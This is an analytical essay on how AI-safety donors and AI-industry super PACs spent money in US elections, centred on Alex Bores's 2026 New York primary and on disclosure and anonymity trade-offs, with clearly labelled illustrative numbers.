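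### Carrick Flynn in Oregon, 2022

Carrick Flynn, a policy researcher who had never held office, ran on preventing pandemics in the crowded May 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. A super PAC called Protect Our Future spent about $10 million on his behalf. Nearly all of the $28 million it raised and spent that year came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and bet that a very large sum could put a knowledgeable newcomer into Congress. Bankman-Fried was not acting strictly as an AI safety donor, since the committee's stated concerns were pandemics and the long-term future rather than AI rules, but he came from the same movement.

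Flynn's funding was public, and his rivals asked what a cryptocurrency billionaire living in the Bahamas wanted from a district around Salem. Many voters first learned about Flynn from Oregon news coverage of his backer. The dispute grew when the House Majority PAC, a group close to the Democratic leadership that normally reserves its money for races against Republicans, also spent close to $1 million on Flynn. Several of his rivals protested together, and Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, publicly called the intervention wrong. The political committee of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus supported Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won with roughly twice Flynn's votes.

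Protect Our Future denied that it served Bankman-Fried's business interests. A critic later counted 16 of its 27 candidates as friendly to cryptocurrency or well placed on committees that mattered to the industry. That count means little without knowing how many other Democrats would have fitted the same description. Flynn had no obvious link to crypto, but his opponents could object to the size of the spending whatever its purpose.

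Flynn's race against Salinas is the clearest case of a donor's money becoming the main argument against a candidate, but it doesn't show that he lost because of that argument. Salinas had a voting record and local allies, while Flynn began with almost no public profile. The ads probably won him most of the votes he got. If donors had spent only $2 million and the press had been less hostile, he might have done better, or he might have finished much lower.

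The forum post *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* called some of the criticism unfair and suggested that what effective altruists had learned might be worth more than the race had cost. A contributor to *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* thought it well known that money can't "brute force election results", and worried that Bankman-Fried's approach had crowded out better ones. The contributor liked the idea of building a good local reputation first, but feared that donors would pay for local projects of little value.

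Safety donors next put major backing behind a better-known candidate, Alex Bores. He was a member of the New York State Assembly and the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes.

### How much the safety side spent on Alex Bores

Bores ran to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the primary all but decides the seat. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, beat Bores in the primary by about 39% to 35%, with Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, well behind in third.

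Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores. Published figures for Public First's spending on his side run from about $11 million to $15 million, mostly because they were counted up to different dates. A filing signed on 10 June by the network's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), shows a running total of $3.94 million. A week later, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put the total above $6 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, written just after the vote, put it at more than $13 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which adds up committees' FEC filings, gives $15.03 million as of 1 December, all of it spent through Jobs and Democracy.

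| Date of count | Public First's spending for Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | $3.01M | Transformer's tracker |
| 10 June | $3.94M | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| 17 June | over $6M | Brown and colleagues |
| Just after the 23 June vote | over $13M | Transformer |
| 1 December | $15.03M | Transformer's tracker |

In Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the treasurer acknowledged the FEC's concern about its late reports in the spring and promised better procedures. He also explained that the filing software had kept a refunded advertising purchase in the quarterly total, so totals calculated from these filings can be slightly too high.

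A later count in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) still implies a lower figure for Public First. It put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13.2 million for Public First after subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million. But $15 million fits better with the broadest total, the "more than $29 million" that WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported from AI and technology groups on both sides. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor, put $3.3 million into a pro-Bores super PAC called You Can Push Back. Dream NYC, a super PAC backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism, spent $2.5 million, and Guardrails Alliance spent at least $250,000. Adding these to Public First's $15.03 million and Leading the Future's $8.1 million makes $29.2 million.

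Safety groups spent about $21 million for Bores, more than two and a half times what Leading the Future spent against him. Most accounts of the race put the safety groups' total at $19 million. Public First reported nearly three-quarters of its share in filings made after 10 June, less than two weeks before the vote, though it may have spent some of that money earlier and reported it late.

### The attacks on his backers

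Leading the Future's advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government contracts, and for his support from rival PACs. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Brown and colleagues that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were trying to buy the seat. The other candidates made similar criticisms. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate in early June, Lasher said Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while another company and a crypto billionaire paid to elect him. Schlossberg said Bores's proposed regulation would be "a dream come true" for technology companies, and on another occasion that he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

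Lasher overlooked Anthropic's condition that its gifts to Public First Action not be spent on candidates. But the gifts could still help candidates indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for the group's issue advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Whether that happened depends on what Public First Action would have spent on issues without Anthropic's gifts, which only its managers can know.

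Voters had little information about who funded Jobs and Democracy. It had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, about 94% of it from other parts of the Public First network. The donors it named included Jan Leike of Anthropic, who gave $100,000, and an employee of Meta's AI laboratory, who gave $50,000. Brad Carson, who runs the network, said that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He described the contest as "two philosophical movements fighting it out", both with wealthy supporters.

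Dream NYC was easy to describe as one person's project because Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, had given $290,000 of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

Bores's own donors were less dominated by one company. In early June, Transformer's tracker listed 56 donations from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, along with 30 from Google employees and 21 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the attacks on Bores. Anthropic employees gave just over half of the money from the five AI companies listed.

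Bores's donors were also mostly from outside the district. Almost half of the money he had raised by February came from California, according to City & State (2026). Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, supplied 17% of his total, slightly more than all of Manhattan. His spokeswoman replied that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him and that he was raising money from ordinary Americans wherever he could. That reply is effective against a charge of capture by one company, but less so against the older and simpler complaint, which Flynn had also faced, that outsiders are choosing the district's representative.

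The race also produced the safety side's closest thing to an astroturfing case. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts praising Bores and evidence linking them to You Can Push Back, according to The Verge Today. The super PAC declined to comment. If it did pay for posts that looked like the opinions of ordinary New Yorkers, it did what Leading the Future's nonprofit arm had done with influencers that spring. Politico also asked Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy whether they were responsible, so one donor's suspected tactic was already eroding some trust in other groups.

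Bores and his allies responded mainly by attacking the other side's funding. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 on its first advertising purchase of the election, two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose (covered by Wimbish in The American Prospect). Both camps were now arguing about corruption instead of AI policy, and Bores's complaints about money made it harder for him to say that his own backers were irrelevant.

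### Whether the money hurt him

Bores gained ground over the campaign. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied that he had a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, they implied 31% and 68%. Both men rose because traders had lost confidence in the other candidates, but Bores's share of their combined chances also grew, from 14% to 31%. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind Lasher. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

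Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). He may be partly right, since the attacks brought Bores national coverage. But Bores had entered the race only in October 2025, and most little-known candidates poll badly in their first month and do better once they start campaigning, whether or not anyone attacks them.

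By 4 June, safety groups had reported spending $5.5 million for Bores, and Leading the Future had reported spending $4.2 million against him. May polls already had the race within four points. Safety groups then reported about $15 million more, and Leading the Future about $4 million more. Bores lost by four points, so the safety groups' later, larger round of spending brought no visible gain.

A growing backlash against his backers could explain this, since the debates about Anthropic's role took place in the same weeks. But there are more ordinary explanations. Late ads reach voters who have already seen many others, and some of them had probably made up their minds. The polls may also have overstated his support. With two candidates near 39% and 35%, a poll of 500 voters has a margin of error of about 7.5 points on the gap between them, so the apparent narrowing between April and May could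 be mostly noise.

Lasher also had advantages that would explain a four-point win without any AI money on either side. His former boss, Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, endorsed him. Governor Kathy Hochul, whose policy director he had been, also endorsed him, as did the city comptroller and the Manhattan borough president, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave about $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Lasher represented part of the West Side, and Bores part of the East Side.

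Lasher, like Flynn, benefited from a billionaire's money, but Bloomberg's support doesn't seem to have hurt him much. New Yorkers knew Bloomberg as a former mayor, and Lasher had once worked for him. Voters may object to donors whose interest in the district they can't understand, rather than to rich donors in general. If so, a safety donor from California has a problem that smaller donations wouldn't solve.

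At least one reader of Transformer, a specialist AI publication, thought less of Bores because of his backers. The reader commented under its analysis that he might have had more credibility on AI if he hadn't been taking millions from Anthropic. Bores hadn't taken any such sum from the company, and one comment doesn't show how many voters felt the same way.

### What the defeat cost the cause

Lasher's victory speech is better evidence of a legitimacy cost than the vote itself. He told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He treated Public First's side and Leading the Future's side alike, although only Public First's side wanted the rules he supported. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and called for a national pause in data centre construction.

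If the speech describes how he will behave, safety groups may have lost some access to a politician who agrees with them. A donor can reply that a winner's votes for AI safeguards matter more than access to him. Winners also have good reason to claim independence on election night, so Lasher's meetings in 2027 will be a better test, particularly whether he meets with AI safety researchers who had nothing to do with the campaign.

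The two candidates were similar, so on policy alone Public First's network spent $15 million on a fairly small difference. Six days before the vote, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." The case for the spending therefore has to rest on the signal it sent to everyone else. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, made that argument in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target them for regulating AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that it would stand behind them.

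Bores (2026) had similarly written in The Nation that a victory would show other leaders that "the spending can be withstood". By that standard his loss was a failure, even though Lasher shared many of his views. Larsen likewise said he got involved in response to threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

Other politicians don't seem to have seen Bores's defeat as a complete failure. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate after denouncing money from AI super PACs. Leading the Future's statement on the New York result did not mention Bores. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused his defeat, but a group facing public backlash would also have had reason to keep quiet. Greg Brockman later withheld $25 million, which suggests that the victory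 also hurt the industry side.

### Democrats who objected

Outside money in a primary helps one member of a party against another, so it tends to anger people in that party. Protect Our Future spent only in Democratic primaries in 2022, and progressives complained that Bankman-Fried was working against them. One candidate it backed, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, beat the progressive Nida Allam.

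Allam challenged Foushee again in March 2026. By then Foushee was co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million to support her. Foushee won narrowly according to NDTV Profit, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* says she "sailed to primary victory". If the race was close, the safety money may have saved a useful ally, and Allam's supporters would have good reason to blame it for her defeat. Otherwise, Public First annoyed progressives for little benefit.

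Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, has made the progressive complaint most directly. A comment on the forum post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* quotes him as saying that the institutional AI safety coalition is comfortable with "coziness around AI development" and worried by people who want to pause it, and that "they're spending a lot of dollars to go after us." Shakir thinks safety donors don't go far enough and spend money to keep stricter critics of AI out of office, while Sacks accuses them of exaggerating the danger.

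The Foushee race partly fits his description, because the safety network supported the incumbent over a progressive. But that doesn't show that Public First chose her to stop Allam. A network that wants laws passed has an obvious reason to help a member who already leads her party's work on AI.

Guardrails Alliance, which grew out of progressive groups, campaigned against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and spent another $300,000 backing Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him in November (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts the spending against Gomez at over $1 million. Both candidates were Democrats, which California allows in a general election, so the money could not win the party an extra seat. Democrats who cared most about taking the House could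 fairly ask why a group on their side of the AI debate hadn't spent it against a Republican. Guardrails Alliance did spend a similar amount against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican who also lost, but that doesn't remove the objection to the Gomez campaign.

Its supporters would answer that Democrats who take the industry's money won't believe a warning unless some of them lose their seats. Leading the Future used the same logic against Bores. The tactic is hard to condemn in one case and defend in the other, except by saying that one cause is better.

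Safety donors therefore draw criticism from progressive Democrats when they back an incumbent such as Foushee, and from the party's establishment when they oppose one such as Gomez. Supporting Democrats against Republicans would avoid both complaints but would damage Public First's claim to work with either party. Donors could also stay out of candidates' races entirely. A commenter on the Bores update thought, though he said he might be wrong, that Coefficient Giving's political arm usually avoids candidates "largely because reputational costs may harm EA cause areas". If he is right, the largest safety donor had already concluded that the reputational risk was real.

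### The two networks' results

After the November election, NDTV Profit reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First had backed won, or 59%. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, or 85%, with two still undecided. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who had led the work on a similarly ambitious AI law in Colorado.

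The two networks backed different kinds of candidates, so these percentages don't show that voters punish candidates for safety money. Leading the Future supported many people in safe seats, where the favourite nearly always wins whoever pays for the advertising, and both networks stayed out of most close general elections. To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose that candidates in safe seats win 98% of the time and all others win 40% of the time, whichever network supports them.

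| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| In safe seats (assumed) | 5 | 38 |
| In other races (assumed) | 12 | 10 |
| Expected winners | 9.7 | 41.2 |
| Actual winners | 10 | 41 |

Under these assumptions, both networks do equally well in each kind of race, and the gap comes entirely from their choice of races. The real split between safe and risky races may differ, but the 59% and 85% figures are compatible with no difference in how voters reacted to the money.

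Leading the Future's total also leaves out its most important win, the defeat of Bores. It opposed him but did not back Lasher, so the race doesn't appear among its 48 candidates, though it presumably counts as one of Public First's seven losses. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters swung towards the Democrats in November and most Republicans in close races lost, including those supported by either AI network. Public First's Republican arm backed several of them, but it would be a mistake to blame their safety donors for losses in a national swing.

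Success rates can also look quite different when measured by dollars instead of seats. White's *Election results*, which tracks AI and crypto super PACs together, reports that primary money achieved its goal in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side, because groups spend more when the result is in doubt. Similarly, Bores was one of Public First's 17 candidates but accounted for about 81% of Jobs and Democracy's advertising spending. The network's year looks much worse by dollars than its 10 out of 17 record.

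Donors may gain little even when their candidate wins. Byron Donalds won the Florida governor's race with Leading the Future's help, then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Safety donors could likewise help elect a politician who later decides that AI is not worth a fight.

### Why results can't isolate a backlash

Nobody knows how Bores would have done without safety money, or with the same money from donors nobody attacked. His final share is the sum of at least five quantities, and the election results give only the total. The two invented accounts below both end at 35%.

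| Effect on Bores's share, in percentage points | Small backlash | Large backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no AI money on either side | 25 | 33 |
| Damage from Leading the Future's ads | −3 | −5 |
| Attention and sympathy from being attacked | +6 | +3 |
| Gain from safety groups' ads | +8 | +8 |
| Loss from objections to his backers | −1 | −4 |
| Final share | 35 | 35 |

If the first column is right, the donors' spending brought an outsider close to winning and the accusations had little effect. If the second is right, the accusations lost him four points, which was his margin of defeat. In both columns the safety money helped him overall, because the advertising gained him more support than the backlash lost him. The polls are too noisy to show which column is right, though they could rule out some other versions of the table.

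Comparing many races is difficult because donors don't choose them at random. Safety groups enter a race because a candidate supports AI rules, because the race looks winnable or because an opponent has attacked their ally, and each of these affects the result apart from the money. Each side's spending also responds to the other's. *Epistemic spot check*, a forum post about the value of donating to Bores, discusses a rough estimate that cut that value by 10% in case extra funds for him provoked more spending against him, and suggests that 10% was too low. Spending against Bores then drew in far more spending for him. A statistical comparison would treat heavy safety spending as a cause of a candidate's trouble when it was often a response to it.

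There are also too few races to detect a modest backlash. Suppose primary results vary with a standard deviation of about 10 points for reasons unrelated to AI, and a backlash lowers a candidate's result by two points. Even if donors chose their races at random, a researcher would need roughly 390 races with safety money and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the House has only 435 seats.

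An experiment inside one district could do much better. A researcher would randomly divide its voting precincts into two groups and send voters in one group letters that accurately describe who is funding a candidate. Both groups would see the same television ads and news, and the researcher could compare official precinct results instead of relying on polls. If precinct results vary by about four points after allowing for earlier elections, about 63 precincts in each group would be enough to detect a two-point loss. With a third group, the researcher could also compare letters that name an AI company with letters that name a foundation, which would show whether voters object to rich donors or to Anthropic.

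Sending four letters to 400 voters in each of 63 precincts would cost about $100,000 at an assumed dollar per letter, which is small by the standards of these campaigns. Jobs and Democracy spent $92,162 on one newspaper ad purchase for Bores in the last week of the race, according to Citation Needed (2026).

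## Disclosure, anonymity and other ways to limit the cost

Leading the Future accused Anthropic of trying to buy Bores a seat in Congress, although Anthropic had forbidden the use of its gifts in elections. Few people knew about that condition, partly because of how the company had announced the money.

### A gift that could not pay for campaigns

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million for Public First Action, which it described as a bipartisan 501(c)(4) that would educate the public about AI. Anticipating the charge of self-interest, Anthropic argued that good rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. But it mentioned no limit on how the group could spend the money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), published the same day, presented the gift as support for the safety side in congressional races,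 as did many other news stories.

In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected others who had assumed that they could be, and admitted that Transformer had made the same assumption. A spokesperson said Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections".

Anthropic had a legal reason to restrict its gift. Before the gift, the Washington Examiner had reported in *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* that Anthropic held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and that federal law bars contractors from giving to candidates, parties or political committees. A contractor could get around the ban by giving to a nonprofit that then funded a super PAC. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said that earmarking money for this would be illegal, but that the FEC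 rarely acted. It had fined one contractor $56,000 over a $300,000 donation. Anthropic revealed its restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban.

Transformer wrote that the two months of confusion had probably helped Public First. The group looked like a match for Leading the Future, and people assumed that a fast-growing company would give it many millions more. This may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who feared the industry's money. But Public First's opponents had also read the stories, and were still attacking Bores over Anthropic's money in June, two months after the correction.

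Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (22 July 2026) describes a second gift, after the $20 million from February. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the total at $40 million and said in the opening paragraph that neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local elections. The April statement had mentioned only federal elections.

Even this didn't end the confusion. In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* called Public First Action a super PAC and said that Anthropic had supplied half of its $80 million. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group announced that total on 30 June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. If the group's figure is right, Anthropic's share was at most a quarter then and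 no more than 40% after its second gift.

Besides freeing other donors' money for elections, Anthropic's gifts may raise the amount that Public First Action can legally spend on elections. Under tax rules, election work can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must be less than half of the group's spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education lets the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. By November the group had passed at least $26.3 million to super PACs, so on that reading it would need to spend more than that on other work. Anthropic's $40 million could cover all of it.

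### Donors nobody can name

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The total was $24.3 million, compared with the $5.5 million Transformer had counted in April. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, all of that money came from donors it has not named.

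The secrecy clashes with the group's demand for openness from AI companies. As Transformer argued, it also weakens the group's complaint that Leading the Future hides its real aims, because Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors. However, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the FEC accusing Leading the Future's two affiliates of using shell companies to conceal what they were buying. If the allegation is true, voters could see who gave the money but not how the affiliates spent it.

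Figures on other groups support Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who called Public First's arrangement "pretty standard". Shaw (2026) found that three super PACs aligned with party leaders in Congress took roughly $44 million through affiliated nonprofits in the first quarter of 2026. By late August, more than 130 nonprofits that don't disclose their donors had given at least $642 million to super PACs and similar committees, according to an analysis in The Nation (2026).

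But that was only 14% of the large contributions the analysis covered. Many groups take money this way, but few of the big ones can depend on it as heavily as Jobs and Democracy does. It had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, and Public First Action's $15.4 million would be about three-quarters of that, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same dates.

Another defence is that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Information about AI models lets outsiders check whether the models are dangerous, while campaign disclosure is meant to prevent corruption. Someone could reasonably care more about the first. Transformer accepts this difference but argues that both give the public a way to check on powerful organisations. The distinction is sound, but it takes much longer to explain than the charge of hypocrisy.

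Some donors may also need protection. An OpenAI researcher who openly gave to Public First would be supporting the opponents of a committee that the company's president funds. The groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 had reason to think a company would look for their funders. But anonymity protects a billionaire just as well, and outsiders can't tell which kind of donor they are dealing with.

### A payment revealed after the vote

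Public First Action also gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund spent $1 million on ads supporting Manny Rutinel in a Colorado congressional primary and another $1 million on ads against his opponent, Shannon Bird. The ads were about immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights, so they gave voters no reason to suspect that an AI group was involved. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the payment the day after Rutinel won. The fund did not have to report the source until later in July.

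Public First's spokesman said the fund had chosen the ads itself and he expected it to report the money. The fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, so its support was probably sincere, and it was well placed to reach voters in a district that is 40% Latino. But it spent exactly as much on the race as Public First had given it, and its ads began only three weeks before the vote.

Public First may have wanted to avoid annoying its allies as well as to keep voters uninformed. The Democrats' main House super PAC had discouraged AI groups from spending in the race, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, compared the tactic to "pop up PACs", which groups create just before an election to exploit gaps in the reporting schedule. A group aligned with AIPAC had recently hidden $5.3 million in Illinois in a similar way.

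This was undisclosed money spent under a trusted name, though not clearly astroturfing, since Latino Victory Fund is a real organisation with its own history and had already endorsed Rutinel. The spending put some of the risk on the fund, because its next endorsement may look as if someone paid for it.

Public First had used another group's super PAC before. It supported Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress through a committee funded partly by Garry Tan, who had mocked effective altruists over Wiener's AI bill in 2024. It disclosed that support well before election day. Both candidates won in November, so neither arrangement seems to have done enough damage to change the result.

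### Gifts with names attached

Dario Amodei gave his $1 million on 4 May, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The Washington Examiner reported it on 16 July, more than three weeks after Bores had lost (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). A donor who gives openly can therefore stay out of the news until the vote is over because of when committees file their reports.

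Four of Amodei's colleagues made donations in June: Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Citation Needed lists these gifts, Amodei's and a smaller one under the heading "Anthropic PBC", with a total of $3,154,900. As a federal contractor, Anthropic could not legally have given this money to a super PAC itself. But a casual reader would take the list for a company donation, so the personal gifts make the restriction on Anthropic's $40 million harder to believe.

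OpenAI has the same difficulty. It says Greg Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). Reporters and safety advocates still treat the gift as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want.

Hard money spreads the exposure over more people. The $880,000 that Transformer traced to Anthropic employees by the end of March came from about 70 donors, who gave a median of $6,500 each. Rutinel's campaign later received over $160,000 from Anthropic employees, which requires at least 23 donors under the $7,000 limit. An opponent could more plausibly accuse one company's staff of buying influence with a future congressman than allege billionaire capture, and the filings make that charge easy to document because they list each donor's employer.

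Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that hard money may attract less negative attention because the candidate controls how it is spent. An outside group can embarrass the candidate it supports. Consistent with this, Bores's rivals mostly attacked him over the super PACs, though his many donors in Berkeley also drew criticism. The direct donations were also less tied to one company than the super PAC money. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000 to candidates in the same period, and many of the biggest donors among them seemed to work on safety.

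Contribution limits make hard money less objectionable, but they also keep it small. Anthropic has set up a political committee, AnthroPAC, which had raised $119,019 from employees but had not yet chosen any candidates when Transformer wrote about it. Its gifts would be legal and disclosed, but they would carry the company's name more prominently than donations from individual employees do.

Guardrails Alliance has tried to solve the problem by changing who appears to be giving. But a committee could raise all its money from tech workers without having many small donors. Lofgren, whose job title is "member of technical staff", is a tech worker by any ordinary definition, yet he could give nearly $1 million to a rival group.

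Guardrails Alliance therefore couldn't answer the astroturfing charge just by disclosing how much of its money came from workers. It would also have to publish how many donors it has and the typical size of their gifts, including those to its 501(c)(4), which the law doesn't require.

### Paying people who already care

The blogger behind The Counterfactual, in a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants donors to spend billions on media and on coalitions of people with their own complaints about AI, such as parents worried about chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves and environmentalists opposed to the gas turbines that power data centres. The blogger says this wouldn't be astroturfing, because the grievances are real, the donors would be named and the advocacy would be public.

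The grievances are real, but that answers only part of the astroturfing charge, which also covers paid advocacy made to look spontaneous, even when the people involved mean what they say. Suppose a mother testifies to a Senate committee about what a chatbot told her son, after a donor-funded group found her, paid for her flight and helped write her statement. If the senators think she came on her own initiative, they have been misled about the campaign, though not about her son. Telling them about the group's role would avoid this. Naming the donor in a tax filing doesn't help unless the senators hear the name too.

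The blogger wants to use the money to turn mild support for regulation into votes and calls to Congress, citing a Yale poll in which only 24% of voters rated AI as important, compared with 84% for the cost of living. Legislators treat calls as a sign of how strongly people feel, but donors would have paid for some of the effort behind these calls. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an official can lose information this way even when the payment is public. Unions and churches also pay organisers to generate calls, though, so safety donors would be doing nothing unusual.

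Donors' reasons may also differ from the campaign's. The blogger writes that not everyone needs to care about losing control of AI. A donor who fears human extinction could therefore pay for ads about electricity bills and disclose the payment without mentioning the fear. People who later learned of the motive might feel tricked. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about Rutinel made a similar point, writing that the late filing hid the source of the money and the ads' content hid the motive. A donor could easily state the motive when disclosing the payment.

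Named donors who explained their aims and funded existing groups would have a good answer to the astroturfing charge. Public First, the largest safety campaign, can't give that answer for its $24.3 million, and Latino Victory Fund couldn't have given it before the Colorado primary.

### Which costs more

| Way of giving | What the public can learn, and when | Accusation it most invites |
|---|---|---|
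| Restricted company gift | The donor at once, but the restriction two months later in Anthropic's case | Self-interest |
| Gift through a 501(c)(4) | The amount passed on, but no names | Billionaire capture |
| Payment through an allied super PAC | Sometimes nothing until after the vote | Astroturfing |
| Named gift to a super PAC | The donor, once the committee files | Self-interest or capture |
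| Hard money | Each donor's name and employer | One company's staff buying access |
| Group presented as worker-led | Super PAC donors, but not those of its 501(c)(4) | Astroturfing |

A donor who gives openly offers opponents a target straight away. An anonymous donor avoids that but risks a more damaging story later, because the concealment becomes part of the accusation. Some invented numbers show when the gamble pays. As in the earlier model, q is the share of the audience who learn about an open gift and d is the discount they apply. After a hidden gift comes to light, a larger share Q learns about it and applies a larger discount D. If π is the chance that the gift comes to light before the vote, anonymity costs less when

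**π < qd/(QD)**

With q = 0.1 and d = 0.3, openness reduces the campaign's effect by 3%. With Q = 0.3 and D = 0.5, exposure reduces it by 15%, so hiding the money is better for the campaign if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Opponents can also attack the secrecy without finding out any names. If that attack always reduces the campaign's effect by 1.5%, hiding the money is better only if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

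The filing calendar can make the real chance much lower than that. Public First's payment in Colorado was very unlikely to come out before the primary, but the fund would have to report it soon afterwards. The harm then falls on the next campaign, or on allies such as Latino Victory Fund. Donors have good reason to hide if they care about a single race, but much less if they plan to keep campaigning for years.

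The clearest loss on record followed a publicly disclosed donation. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Brockman wrote that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for staff, and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took this as proof that "the pressure is working". The $25 million Brockman withheld is more than any safety group is known to have lost over its donors. If he had given anonymously, his staff and Casar would have had little to press him about.

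But Brockman was funding a position that most voters dislike. Anthropic gave openly to the more popular side and doubled its gift five months later. *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that the second gift could revive the company's feud with the White House. Any such damage would be hard to separate from the effects of the dispute over the Pentagon contract.

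Hidden money has produced more embarrassing stories but smaller measurable losses. Build American AI's secret payments became public in May because its agency offered one to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers. The Tech Oversight Project's press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (4 May 2026) accused Build American AI of laundering its talking points. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes a later report that linked the nonprofit to two X accounts posing as opposite sides of the AI debate. Leading the Future said it had dropped a contractor over a separate exposure, and it kept spending.

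Public First's secrecy hasn't visibly hurt its fundraising either. The group says it raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, more than two months after Transformer's article on its unnamed donors. Outsiders can't verify that figure, and some donors may have given because the group doesn't name them.

These cases favour anonymity slightly, but they are a biased sample. Gifts that stay secret never appear in the record, so nobody knows how often concealment succeeds. The record also omits the harm exposure does to other people, such as an advocate whom a legislator trusts less after reading about someone else's hidden payment. In the sponsorship experiments, exposed deception did more harm than an ordinary donor's name, which weighs against anonymity.

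## Backlash against wealthy donors in other causes

The AI super PACs have existed for little more than a year, too short a time to tell whether bad publicity about a donor will fade or lead to new laws. Wealthy people have funded other causes for much longer. Three useful cases are Mark Zuckerberg's grants to election offices in 2020, Michael Bloomberg's money for gun control, and the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in two elections with very different results.

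### Zuckerberg and Chan's election grants

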